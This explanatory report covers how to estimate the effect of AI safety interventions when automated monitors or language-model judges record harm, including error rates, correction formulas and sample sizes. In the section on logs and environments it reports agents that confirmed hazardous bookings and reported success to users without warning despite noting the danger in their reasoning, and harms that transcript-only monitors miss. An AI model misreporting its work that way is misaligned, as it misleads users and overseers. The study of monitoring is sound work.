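# Measuring the harms of AI interventions when only automated monitors record the outcome

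## How a safety trial records harm through a monitor

A safety trial compares an AI system with and without some change, such as a new model, an output filter or a reworded prompt, to find out whether the change raises or lowers the harm the system does. Researchers often cannot check every conversation for harm, so they run a monitor instead. The monitor is an automated classifier, or a language model prompted to act as a judge, that reads each conversation and returns a yes/no flag or a score. This output is the monitor's reading. A harm label is the verdict of the reference standard, a slower and more trusted procedure such as expert review. Monitors miss some harmful conversations and flag some harmless ones, so the difference in readings between the two versions of the system may be larger or smaller than the difference in harm, or even in the opposite direction.

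Language models have been used for this purpose since about 2023. In *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms*, Magooda, Helyar and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) had GPT-4 annotate simulated conversations against guidelines that domain experts had written. They summarized the results as a "defect rate", the share of conversations that GPT-4 marked as meeting the definition of a defect. They warned that this rate is only a relative measure, because a system with a rate of 0% failed no test in the current set but could still cause the harm. They thought the rates of two systems could be compared if the test set was identical. Human annotators had also scored 266 answers from 1 to 5 for whether the source text supported the answer. GPT-4 gave the same score in 60% of these cases and came within one point in 80.5%.

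### Why trials rely on monitors

The harms in question are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. These are rates of user distress, and harmful replies to those users must be rarer still. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) automatically classified 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

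Detecting changes in rare outcomes requires large trials. Suppose a change halves the rate of a harm from 2% of conversations to 1%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial needs about 2,300 labelled conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level. If the rate starts at 0.15% and halves, the trial needs about 31,000 in each group. Existing experiments on the effects of AI are mostly far smaller. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies of how access to language models changes human performance, and the median study had 110 participants. If a study of that size were split evenly and the harm rates were 2% and 1%, the expected number of people harmed would be about one in the first group and half a person in the second.

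Experts cannot read at this scale. The psychiatrists and psychologists who worked with OpenAI reviewed just over 1,800 model responses. AI agents, which work through long tasks with software tools, can produce transcripts too long for people to read in full. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) cite evaluation runs of 100 million to 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. They built automated scanners to look for flaws in agent tests and checked them against human graders, who read about 1,500 transcripts in all. The scanners found real flaws, including some that the human reviewers would have struggled to find unaided, but their performance varied considerably between tests, types of flaw and the models that powered them.

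The same paper calculates how many transcripts a reader must check, without finding a flaw, to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more. A human who catches 80% of flaws must read about 75, while a scanner that catches 50% must read about 120. Scanning the extra 45 transcripts costs very little, which makes the scanner attractive even though it misses more flaws. But the calculation leaves out false alarms because it applies only when nothing is flagged, and false alarms do matter in a trial that compares two groups.

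Importance sampling reduces the number of conversations a trial needs, but an automated monitor still has to decide which outputs are harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes this method because a test that draws only one or a few outputs per prompt can miss rare harmful ones. Researchers draw outputs from a second model that produces the harmful behaviour more often, then reweight them to estimate how often the original model would have produced it.

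### The intervention, the arms and the target

A safety trial tests a change, called the intervention, by comparing groups called arms. The treated arm gets the intervention and the control arm does not. One example is OpenAI's October 2025 update of GPT-5. Another is the addition of safety summaries to ChatGPT, meant to help it recognise risk that becomes clear only over time; OpenAI compared responses with and without them. In medicine, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested an "evidence-sufficiency" wrapper around the prompts of clinical language models by running the same cases with and without it. This is possible when the cases are stored test questions. A live conversation happens only once, with one version of the system, so researchers have to decide which version each user gets.

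Random assignment leaves that decision to chance. Without it, a change in harm is hard to attribute to a new model. Sharma and colleagues found that, in conversations on which users had left feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for the kind of harm they studied rose over a year, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released two new models. They did not attribute the rise to the models. The mix of people who leave feedback might have changed over the same months, or users might have come to trust AI more. If chance had decided who talked to the old model and who talked to the new one during the same weeks, neither change would have favoured one arm over the other.

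The quantity that the trial is after can now be written down. Let *Y* be 1 if a case is harmful and 0 if it is not. Each case in the trial has two potential outcomes: *Y*(1), what would happen with the intervention, and *Y*(0), what would happen without it. Only one of them ever comes about. The target is the difference in the rate of true harm,

τ = Pr(*Y*(1) = 1) − Pr(*Y*(0) = 1),

taken over the cases in the trial. A negative τ means that the intervention reduces harm. This is the average treatment effect as statisticians usually define it, and it presupposes that one user's assignment does not alter another user's outcome. It also presupposes that the intervention stays the same throughout. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed regard that as a particular difficulty with AI, because a developer may update a model or its safety filters halfway through a study.

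Randomization does not guarantee that the arms of a particular trial are balanced, that the estimate is precise or that the average effect holds in another population, a point that *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) takes from the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. The paper gives the example of a trial in which AI-written summaries shorten the time that doctors spend on documentation. Such a trial shows a gain in efficiency but not whether the summaries preserve the clinical meaning, because nobody measured that. Similarly, if a monitor's flag is the only recorded outcome, a randomized trial estimates the intervention's effect on flags, and inferring its effect on harm requires further information.

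### What each sample records

The information linking a monitor's output to actual harm often comes from outside the trial. The setup here follows *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024), which covers experiments whose outcomes are visible only through satellites or phone records. One of its examples is a trial that pays farmers not to burn their fields. The trial has randomly assigned contracts and satellite images of the fields, but no reliable record of which fields burned. A separate set of fields has both satellite images and reports from surveyors who visited them. In a safety trial, the monitor takes the place of the satellite, and the expert reviewer takes the place of the surveyor.

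The trial sample consists of the cases in the two arms. It holds assignments and readings:

| Trial case | Arm | Reading | Harm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treated | Flag | Missing |
| 2 | Control | No flag | Missing |
| 3 | Control | Flag | Missing |
| 4 | Treated | No flag | Missing |

The auxiliary sample consists of other cases, from another place, time or system. It holds readings and harm labels:

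| Auxiliary case | Arm | Reading | Harm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Flag | Harmful |
| B | None | Flag | Harmless |
| C | None | No flag | Harmless |
| D | None | No flag | Harmful |

The target is the relation between arm and harm label, but no row in either table contains both. As Rambachan and colleagues note, an imperfect measure of the outcome generally cannot determine the effect without further assumptions. The auxiliary sample helps only if some property of the monitor holds in both sets of cases. Some auxiliary samples also record whether the intervention was in place, though it was not randomly assigned, and weaker assumptions then suffice.

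It helps if researchers can label some of the trial's own cases. Rambachan and colleagues treat this as an extension of their layout and call the labelled cases a validation sample. For each of these cases, researchers know the arm, the monitor's reading and the outcome. In a safety trial, the labels come from an audit in which experts review a chosen subset of cases from each arm.

Researchers are worse off if they cannot link readings to individual participants. A company may release only totals, such as the number of conversations and the number of flags in each arm. For yes/no readings, researchers can use these totals to compute the flag rate in each arm, but not to review the flagged conversations or adjust for chance differences between the users in each arm. They also cannot tell whether a few users account for most of the flags, which affects the margin of error if the trial assigned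 users rather than single conversations. Privacy is the usual reason for such limits, and milder versions are common. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts and could not follow a person across conversations. This is partly why they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself.

### Error rates and the running example

A table of counts can show a monitor's errors. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides a small one for Ash, a chat system for mental health support. Several of the researchers work for the company behind Ash. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations for signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury, without knowing the verdicts of the monitor, a language-model judge that had read the same conversations.

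| | Clinicians found risk | Clinicians found no risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Judge did not flag | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

What the clinicians looked for here was risk on the user's side and not harm by the system, which in fact offered crisis resources in all six cases. The arithmetic is the same either way. Four quantities follow from the table:

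- The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive: 6 of 600, or 1%.
- Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags: 6 of 6, or 100%.
- The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it flags: 5 of 594, or 0.8%.
- The share of flags that are correct is 6 of 11, or 55%.

Almost half of the judge's flags were wrong even though it cleared more than 99% of the harmless conversations, because harmless conversations outnumber the others by 99 to 1. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Rarity also makes sensitivity hard to measure. Clinical review of 600 conversations found only six positive cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

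This report uses one constructed example throughout, with round numbers. A company adds a safeguard to its chat assistant and randomly assigns conversations to the assistant with or without it. The safeguard reduces the share of conversations that are truly harmful from 2% to 1%, so the effect τ is −1 percentage point. The company does not know these figures because it sees only the flags from a monitor, which has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 3% in both arms. The counts per 10,000 conversations in each arm are as follows.

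| | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 200 | 100 |
| Harmful and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Truly harmless | 9,800 | 9,900 |
| Harmless but flagged | 294 | 297 |
| All flags | 454 | 377 |
| Flag rate | 4.54% | 3.77% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 35% | 21% |

The flag rate in either arm is sensitivity times the share of harmful cases, plus the false positive rate times the share of harmless ones. In the control arm this is 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.0454, and in the treated arm 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0377. Most flags are false alarms in both arms. The share of correct flags falls from 35% in the control arm to 21% in the treated arm because the safeguard leaves less harm to find, even though the monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in both.

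Rates of 80% and 3% are not far from those of a commercial product. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on fraud, gambling harm and similar categories. On English text, the service caught 88.6% of harmful cases and flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. It did worse on conversations than on single messages, catching 87.7% of harmful cases and flagging 3.1% of harmless ones. The false positive rate also depended heavily on the kind of harmless text. The service flagged 5.8% of texts that differed from a harmful one by a minimal edit, and none of the 358 educational, retrospective or unrelated texts. This is one reason to be careful about applying a false positive rate measured on an auxiliary sample to a trial.

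### What the 2026 guidelines ask about harm data

Standards for trials of this kind are at an early stage. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines, drawn largely from medicine, psychology and economics, but notes that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. The guidelines cover trials that randomize people to have or not have access to an AI system and then measure what happens to those people. A trial that compares two versions of an assistant therefore falls somewhat outside their stated scope, though little of their advice on harm depends on who or what is randomized.

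Under Guideline 21, researchers name the categories of harm in advance, collect harm data in both arms with the same instruments, and report every harm by group with its frequency, severity and duration, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. They also check whether more people drop out of one arm than the other, since dropout can be a sign of harm. Under other guidelines, human graders should not know which arm an output came from, scoring criteria should be the same for both arms, and a participant identifier should link each person's assignment to their outcomes, a link that arm totals lack. The guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. In the running example, this would raise the number of labelled conversations from about 2,300 to about 3,900 per arm.

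The requirement to use identical instruments prevents a trial from using a strict monitor in one arm and a lenient one in the other, but it does not ensure equal errors. The intervention changes the text that the monitor reads, which can change how often the monitor is wrong. An appendix to the guidelines notes that a measure which is valid in one condition need not be equivalent across conditions, and calls for a test of whether it is. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) describes this problem in research that steers a model by altering its internal activations. Strong alterations can damage the model's language, and a safety judge may class the resulting short, repetitive or incoherent text as unsafe although it contains no usable harmful content. Although the same judge had read both arms under the same instructions, the researchers therefore counted an output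 as harmful only if it was also coherent, and checked their main conclusions against a second judge.

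## What counts as the true harm

Even a perfect correction of a monitor's readings can only reproduce the harm labels that a reference standard would have given to every case in the trial. If those labels measure something other than the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent, so does the corrected estimate. Social scientists call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a measure captures what it is supposed to.

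### Outputs, actions and injuries

"Harm" in a safety trial can mean a harmful-looking output, a harmful action in an environment, or injury or loss to a person. A transcript contains the most information about the first and the least about the third.

| Target | What a transcript reveals | Possible reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-looking output | The full text | Expert review of the text |
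| Harmful action | The system's commands and its own account of them, but not always their effects | Server logs, or an inspection of the environment |
| Injury or loss | At most, what could foreseeably follow | Medical records, complaints, follow-up of users |

Evidence of what an action did can lie outside the transcript. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent that emails a slide deck to a group, as its user asked. The email looks like routine internal mail in the transcript. Only the mail system's member list shows that the group includes an outside address.

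Looking only at the end result can also miss harms. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that two runs can end in the same final output even though one took unsafe steps on the way. They also cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. They advise researchers to decide what an analysis should establish before reading any logs, and to store the grader's input, rubric and decision with each run. A search for rare incidents, such as deleted databases, should above all avoid missing any, because people can weed out false alarms by hand. In a trial that compares rates, both missed incidents and false alarms matter.

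A harmful AI recommendation may not lead to injury, because people may ignore or correct it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one deployment in African primary care, in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical notes. A safeguard that removed mainly recommendations like the other 48 would reduce harmful outputs without preventing many injuries.

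### The clinical trajectory audit

Chen and colleagues audited the decisions that AI systems make during a patient's care, and measured how closely an automated judge agreed with clinicians about harm. They used 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records, and 108 teaching cases from the public benchmark ASCENT. They split each case into checkpoints. At each checkpoint, an AI system saw only its own earlier decisions and the evidence available by then, and proposed a diagnosis, tests, treatment and next steps. Seven systems worked through the Chinese hospital's cases, and four of those seven also worked through the rest.

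The harm scale ran from 0 (none) through 1 (mild) and 2 (moderate) to 3 (severe, meaning a credible risk of death or lasting injury). Chen and colleagues scored each decision by its most harmful element, including any failure to order a necessary test or treatment, and called decisions scoring 2 or 3 "potentially unsafe". The scores describe what could foreseeably happen if someone followed the advice; no patient was treated on it. Clinical validity was scored separately, because an unjustified test may do little damage and a defensible treatment may still carry risk. At the end of each case, they also recorded whether the final diagnosis was acceptable.

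A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged every decision using rubrics that physicians had written for each disease. For the reference standard, three annotators from a pool of ten with clinical backgrounds independently scored each decision in a random sample of 300 complete runs (1,372 decisions). The median of their scores became the label, except for the 23% of decisions where their harm scores lay two or more levels apart or they disagreed sharply in certain other ways. For those, one of three senior physicians set the label.

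The judge scored 50.0% of all decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the clinicians' labels. Of the decisions that the judge called severe, 71% had a lower severity level in the reference standard. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, 0.28 on whether a decision was clinically unacceptable and 0.21 on whether it was potentially unsafe.

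Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out verdicts at random at their usual rate. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here *p*ₑ is 0.50 × 0.235 + 0.50 × 0.765 = 0.50, so a kappa of 0.21 means that the judge and the reference standard agreed on about 60% of decisions. Working backwards from these figures gives the following table per 100 decisions:

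| | Reference: unsafe | Reference: not unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| Judge: not unsafe | 6.5 | 43.5 | 50 |
| Total | 23.5 | 76.5 | 100 |

The judge therefore had a sensitivity of about 72% and a false positive rate of about 43%, with five false alarms for every missed case. The measured level of harm also depends on which judge is used. On a subset of the hospital cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, Qwen3.8-27B flagged at least one potentially unsafe decision in 98% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 74.5%.

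Kappa is a poor basis for correcting a trial because it depends on the base rate of harm as well as on the monitor. In the running example, the monitor has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both arms, and it classifies about 97% of conversations correctly in each. Yet its kappa is 0.47 in the control arm and 0.32 in the treated arm, because the treated arm contains less harm. Researchers who compared the two kappas might wrongly conclude that the safeguard had made the monitor less accurate.

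### Disagreement among the experts

The annotators also disagreed with one another, especially about harm. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa but can handle changing groups of raters. It was 0.63 for the final diagnosis, 0.28 for validity and 0.23 for harm. In a separate pilot, all ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and agreement was measured with a version of kappa for several raters. It was higher on whether a decision carried moderate or severe potential harm (0.16) than on whether the decision was unacceptable (0.04).

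Some of the gap between the judge and the reference standard must therefore come from noise in the reference labels, which would have come out differently with three other annotators. But noise alone does not explain why the judge labeled more than twice as many decisions unsafe as the reference standard did.

Whether a decision counts as harmful also depends on the rule for combining annotators' scores. Under the audit's median rule, harm scores of 1, 2 and 2 make a decision potentially unsafe. If the rule had required all three annotators to give at least a 2, the same decision would have counted as safe. The share of conversations that are "truly harmful" in the running example, 2%, would differ under another panel or rule.

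Changing the standard can also change the estimated effect of an intervention. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues continued each case from the system's first error, after either a bare instruction to reconsider or a correction that explained the problem. According to the clinicians, the explained correction resolved 73.6% of errors and the bare instruction 24.8%. But a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem followed 30.2% of explained corrections and 19.7% of bare instructions. This increase in new problems was 17, 29 and 16 percentage points in the hospital, MIMIC-IV and ASCENT cases by the judge's ratings, and 9, 17 and 6 by the clinicians' ratings. The clinicians rated only 50 events from each source, so their figures are imprecise, but the judge's estimate was larger for all three sources.

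### A randomized trial scored against expert ratings

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used expert ratings of possible actions, made in advance, so that an automated grader would not have to decide what was harmful. Its benchmark covers 100 cases in which a primary care physician had asked a specialist for advice, and lists 4,249 actions a physician might take in those cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three board-certified physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. Leaving out an appropriate action (rated 7 to 9) counts as a harm of omission, and recommending an inappropriate one (rated 1 to 3) counts as a harm of commission. The harm is more severe the further the rating is from the midpoint of 5, but an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

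The ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. This figure is hard to compare with the agreement in the clinical audit, which looks far worse. A three-point range is lenient on a nine-point scale, and the percentage is not corrected for chance agreement.

The trial enrolled physicians in the United States who worked in general fields such as internal and family medicine. The analysis covered 101 of them. Each wrote management plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions: conventional resources without AI, a chat interface to GPT-5.4, or any resource they liked. This produced 606 plans. Every physician worked under all three conditions, in varying order, so differences in skill between physicians largely cancelled out.

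An automated grader built on Google's Gemini models identified the actions in each plan and matched them to the rated list. The main outcome combined the share of recommended actions that were appropriate with the share of appropriate actions the plan included. Mild, moderate and severe harms carried weights of 1, 8 and 24. Plans scored significantly higher under both conditions that allowed AI than under conventional resources. Wu and colleagues call the gains modest, and physicians using AI scored below many AI systems working alone.

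The grader agreed well with physicians (average kappa 0.804), who reached 0.784 with one another. These figures measure agreement on whether a plan contains a given action, which is much easier to judge than whether the action is dangerous. They show that a monitor can apply expert ratings reliably, but not that the ratings predict injuries. Wu and colleagues caution against reading their harm rates as rates of clinical events. They also found that the grader often counted an action as omitted if the plan only implied it. If AI help led physicians to spell out steps they would have taken anyway, their scores would rise even though their patients' care stayed the same.

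### Checking logs and environments

When an agent acts through software, researchers can sometimes measure harm without a judge. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer and scored them from server logs. In one task, a user asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C, and another that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. A run counted as harmful if the server logged a confirmed booking that the researchers had defined in advance as hazardous for that client.

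In the 450 scenarios where the task itself led the agent to the fact about the person at risk, the general-purpose open-weight and flagship models made the harmful confirmation in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. The agent's message to the user often did not reveal the harm. One DeepSeek model mentioned the conflict in its reasoning in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, yet it usually confirmed the booking and reported success without a warning. A monitor that read only the conversation with the user would have recorded those runs as completed errands.

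Log checks can also miss harms, because they find only hazards that somebody wrote down beforehand. They record a confirmation as harmful even if the agent warns the user immediately afterwards and the user could still cancel. A low rate of harm may only mean that the agent rarely finishes its tasks. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol made the harmful confirmation in 0.2% of runs, but it completed only 24.2% of matching tasks in which the booking was safe. Zhou and colleagues included these safe versions to distinguish caution from failure. Because the websites were simulated, the study measured the agents' actions rather than injuries.

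Setia and colleagues, who work for an AI audit company, tried a more flexible check. They gave a language-model judge read-only tools to inspect the files, browser data and other contents of the environment after an agent had finished. They then compared it with a judge that used the same model but read only the transcript. Unlike a fixed rule that watches for a stolen file at one location, the inspecting judge could find the file under another name. Across 127 real harms, the two judges did as follows:

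| | Transcript judge caught it | Transcript judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment judge caught it | 66 | 33 |
| Environment judge missed it | 10 | 18 |

The environment judge missed harms that left no visible change, such as an agent obeying a malicious instruction without lasting effect. It missed a deletion because it could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed, and it missed a keylogger whose effects had not yet appeared. The transcript judge missed harms when the commands looked ordinary. It seemed to miss more when the task described the action as authorized, but the samples were too small to be sure. Counting a case as harmful if either judge flagged it caught 86% of the harms.

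This extra coverage came with more false alarms. On 86 episodes that people had labelled harmless, the environment judge raised 14 alarms and the transcript judge 6. The labellers also worked from transcripts, so a few of the 14 could be real harms that they could not have seen.

### When the harm labels are wrong

Suppose researchers in the running example correct the monitor so well that they recover exactly the share of conversations expert reviewers would label harmful. The table shows what they would find if the reviewers made mistakes.

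| Reviewers | Labelled harmful, control | Labelled harmful, treated | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no errors | 2.00% | 1.00% | −1.00 |
| Recognize 90% of harmful cases and mislabel 1% of harmless ones | 2.78% | 1.89% | −0.89 |
| The same, but mislabel 2% of harmless cases in the treated arm | 2.78% | 2.88% | +0.10 |

Reviewer errors that are equally common in both arms shrink the measured effect, for the same reason that equal monitor errors do. The absolute effect in the second row is only slightly too small, but the relative reduction falls from 50% to 32% because mislabelled harmless conversations raise the measured rate in both arms.

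Errors that differ between the arms are much more damaging. In the third row, the reviewers are slightly more inclined to label conversations harmful in the treated arm, perhaps because the safeguard adds warnings that make ordinary conversations look risky. Since about 99% of conversations in that arm are harmless, mislabelling one extra percentage point of them is enough to make a real benefit look like an increase in harm. Collecting more labels would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

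### Blinding the reviewers

Reviewers who know which arm a conversation comes from may make errors at different rates in the two arms because they expect the intervention to work. Suppose the intervention had no effect, and 2% of conversations were harmful in both arms. If reviewers labelled 1% of harmless conversations as harmful in both arms, but recognized 90% of harmful ones in the control arm and only 70% in the treated arm, the measured rate of harm would still be 0.4 percentage points lower in the treated arm.

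Letting reviewers see the monitor's verdict causes a different problem, because it pulls their labels towards the verdicts they are supposed to correct. Suppose that reviewers would otherwise be perfect but accept 30% of the monitor's errors. In the control arm of the running example, they would then label 276 conversations in 10,000 as harmful, instead of 200. Measured against these labels, the monitor's sensitivity would appear to be 90% instead of 80%, and its false positive rate 2.1% instead of 3%. The estimated effect would be −0.93 points, which is 30% of the way from the true effect of −1.00 to the raw flags' estimate of −0.77. The error is small here because the raw estimate has the right sign. If it had the wrong sign, the labels would carry part of that mistake into the corrected estimate.

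Chen and colleagues took precautions against both problems. Their annotators never saw the judge's scores or the name of the AI system. In the experiment on corrections, each annotator saw the different continuations of a case in random order, labeled only A to D, and could read the correction itself only after locking in all the ratings. But the annotators knew the patient's documented final diagnosis, which can make an earlier decision look more careless than it was. Because of this risk of hindsight bias, Chen and colleagues told the judge to assess each decision on the evidence available at the time. Apart from the diagnosis, the annotators also saw only that evidence.

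Even when the name of the arm is hidden, reviewers may be able to infer it from the text, for example if the safeguard adds a standard warning. Researchers can remove such passages before review if the passages have no bearing on harm. They can also ask reviewers to guess the arm after labelling. Guesses that are right much more often than chance suggest that the blinding has failed.

Blinding also cannot remove mistakes that reviewers and the monitor share because they read the same transcript. In the example of the emailed slide deck, the monitor and a blinded expert who saw only the transcript would probably both call the message harmless. The case would then enter the auxiliary sample as one the monitor got right.

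## Monitor errors that are the same in both arms

In the simplest case, the harm labels are correct and the monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in both arms. The difference in flag rates between the arms then has the right sign but understates the effect by a fixed factor. Researchers who know both the sensitivity and the false positive rate can calculate that factor and correct for it.

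### From flag rates to harm rates

Let *h* be the share of an arm's conversations that are harmful, *s* the monitor's sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate. The flag rate *r*, already calculated for the running example, is then

*r* = *s* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *h*.

An arm with no harm at all would still have a flag rate of *f*, and each extra percentage point of harm adds *s* − *f* points of flags. Solving for *h* gives

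*h* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews its use in epidemiology, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies the same formula to a language model's failure rate. In the control arm of the running example, the flag rate is 4.54%. Subtracting 3 points of false alarms leaves 1.54 points, and dividing by 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77 gives 2%. In the treated arm, the subtraction leaves 0.77 points, and dividing by 0.77 gives 1%.

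When the two arms share the same error rates, *f* drops out of the difference between them:

*r*₁ − *r*₀ = (*s* − *f*) × (*h*₁ − *h*₀) = (*s* − *f*) × τ,

where the subscript 1 stands for the treated arm and 0 for the control arm. The flag rate falls by 0.77 points, and dividing by 0.77 recovers the true effect of −1 point. The counts show where the missing 0.23 points went. The safeguard makes 100 conversations in every 10,000 harmless. The monitor would have flagged 80 of them as harmful, so those flags disappear, but it now raises false alarms on 3 of the same 100 conversations. The net change is 77 flags. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation.

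Some conclusions need no correction. If the intervention has no effect, the flag rates differ only by chance, so an ordinary significance test on the raw flags is valid even if the error rates are unknown. If *s* is greater than *f*, the true effect also has the same sign as the raw difference and is at least as large.

As with reviewer errors, the relative effect shrinks more than the absolute one. The safeguard halves harm, but flags fall by only 17%. The relative effect shrinks less when the outcome is more common. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives the example of an event that affects 10% of one group and 5% of another. If researchers detect it with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, they will measure a ratio of 1.46 instead of the true ratio of 2. The absolute difference shrinks only from 5 percentage points to 4.25.

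### Fragile levels and a stable difference

Researchers have to estimate the error rates and may get them wrong. The table shows the results of correcting the running example's flag rates with several assumed error rates. The first row uses the true error rates.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false positive rate | Harm, control | Harm, treated | Effect (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
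| 80% | 3% | 2.00% | 1.00% | −1.00 | 50% |
| 80% | 2% | 3.26% | 2.27% | −0.99 | 30% |
| 80% | 4% | 0.71% | −0.30% | −1.01 | 143% |
| 70% | 3% | 2.30% | 1.15% | −1.15 | 50% |

A one-point mistake in the false positive rate moves the estimated harm in each arm by about 1/0.77 = 1.3 points. This exceeds the treated arm's entire harm rate, and in the third row it produces an impossible negative rate. But both arms move in the same direction by almost the same amount, so the estimated effect barely changes. The small change that remains comes from the denominator, which is 0.78 or 0.76 instead of 0.77.

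A mistake in the estimate of the monitor's sensitivity changes the estimated harm rates in both arms and the absolute effect by the same proportion, so the relative reduction stays the same. Researchers therefore mainly need a good estimate of sensitivity to report the absolute effect, and a good estimate of the false positive rate to report harm levels or a relative reduction.

The difference is stable only if both arms have the same false positive rate. If that rate were actually one point higher in the treated arm alone, the estimated effect would be wrong by about 1.3 points.

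A corrected level may rest on very little evidence, as in an HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues reanalyse. Of 225 pregnant women and girls in East Africa who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors gives an estimate of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate would have been 5.7% if the validation study had found no false positives, and −1.0% if it had found two.

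### The cost in sample size

Dividing by *s* − *f* removes the attenuation but does not recover the lost information, because it enlarges the random error in the estimate by the same factor. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*r*₀(1 − *r*₀) + *r*₁(1 − *r*₁)] / (*r*₀ − *r*₁)²

cases in each arm. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square of their sum is 7.85 before rounding.

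| | True labels | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Rates in the two arms | 2% and 1% | 4.54% and 3.77% |
| Sum of variances | 0.0196 + 0.0099 = 0.0295 | 0.0433 + 0.0363 = 0.0796 |
| Squared difference | 0.01² = 0.0001 | 0.0077² = 0.0000593 |
| Cases per arm | 7.85 × 295 ≈ 2,300 | 7.85 × 1,343 ≈ 10,500 |

A trial that uses flags needs about 4.5 times as many conversations. The smaller difference multiplies this number by 1.7, and the extra variance, which comes mostly from false alarms, multiplies it by 2.7. When harm is rare, false alarms therefore increase the number of conversations needed more than missed harms do. The next table repeats the calculation for other monitors, again with harm falling from 2% to 1%.

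| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Fall in flag rate (points) | Cases per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 2,300 |
| 80% | 0% | 0.80 | 2,900 |
| 80% | 1% | 0.79 | 5,400 |
| 100% | 3% | 0.97 | 7,100 |
| 80% | 3% | 0.77 | 10,500 |
| 72% | 43% | 0.29 | 460,000 |

Lowering the false positive rate from 3% to 1% reduces the number of conversations needed by more than raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% does. The last row uses the approximate error rates of the language-model judge in the clinical trajectory audit. That judge detects harm better than chance, but a trial that used it to measure a rare harm would need almost half a million conversations in each arm.

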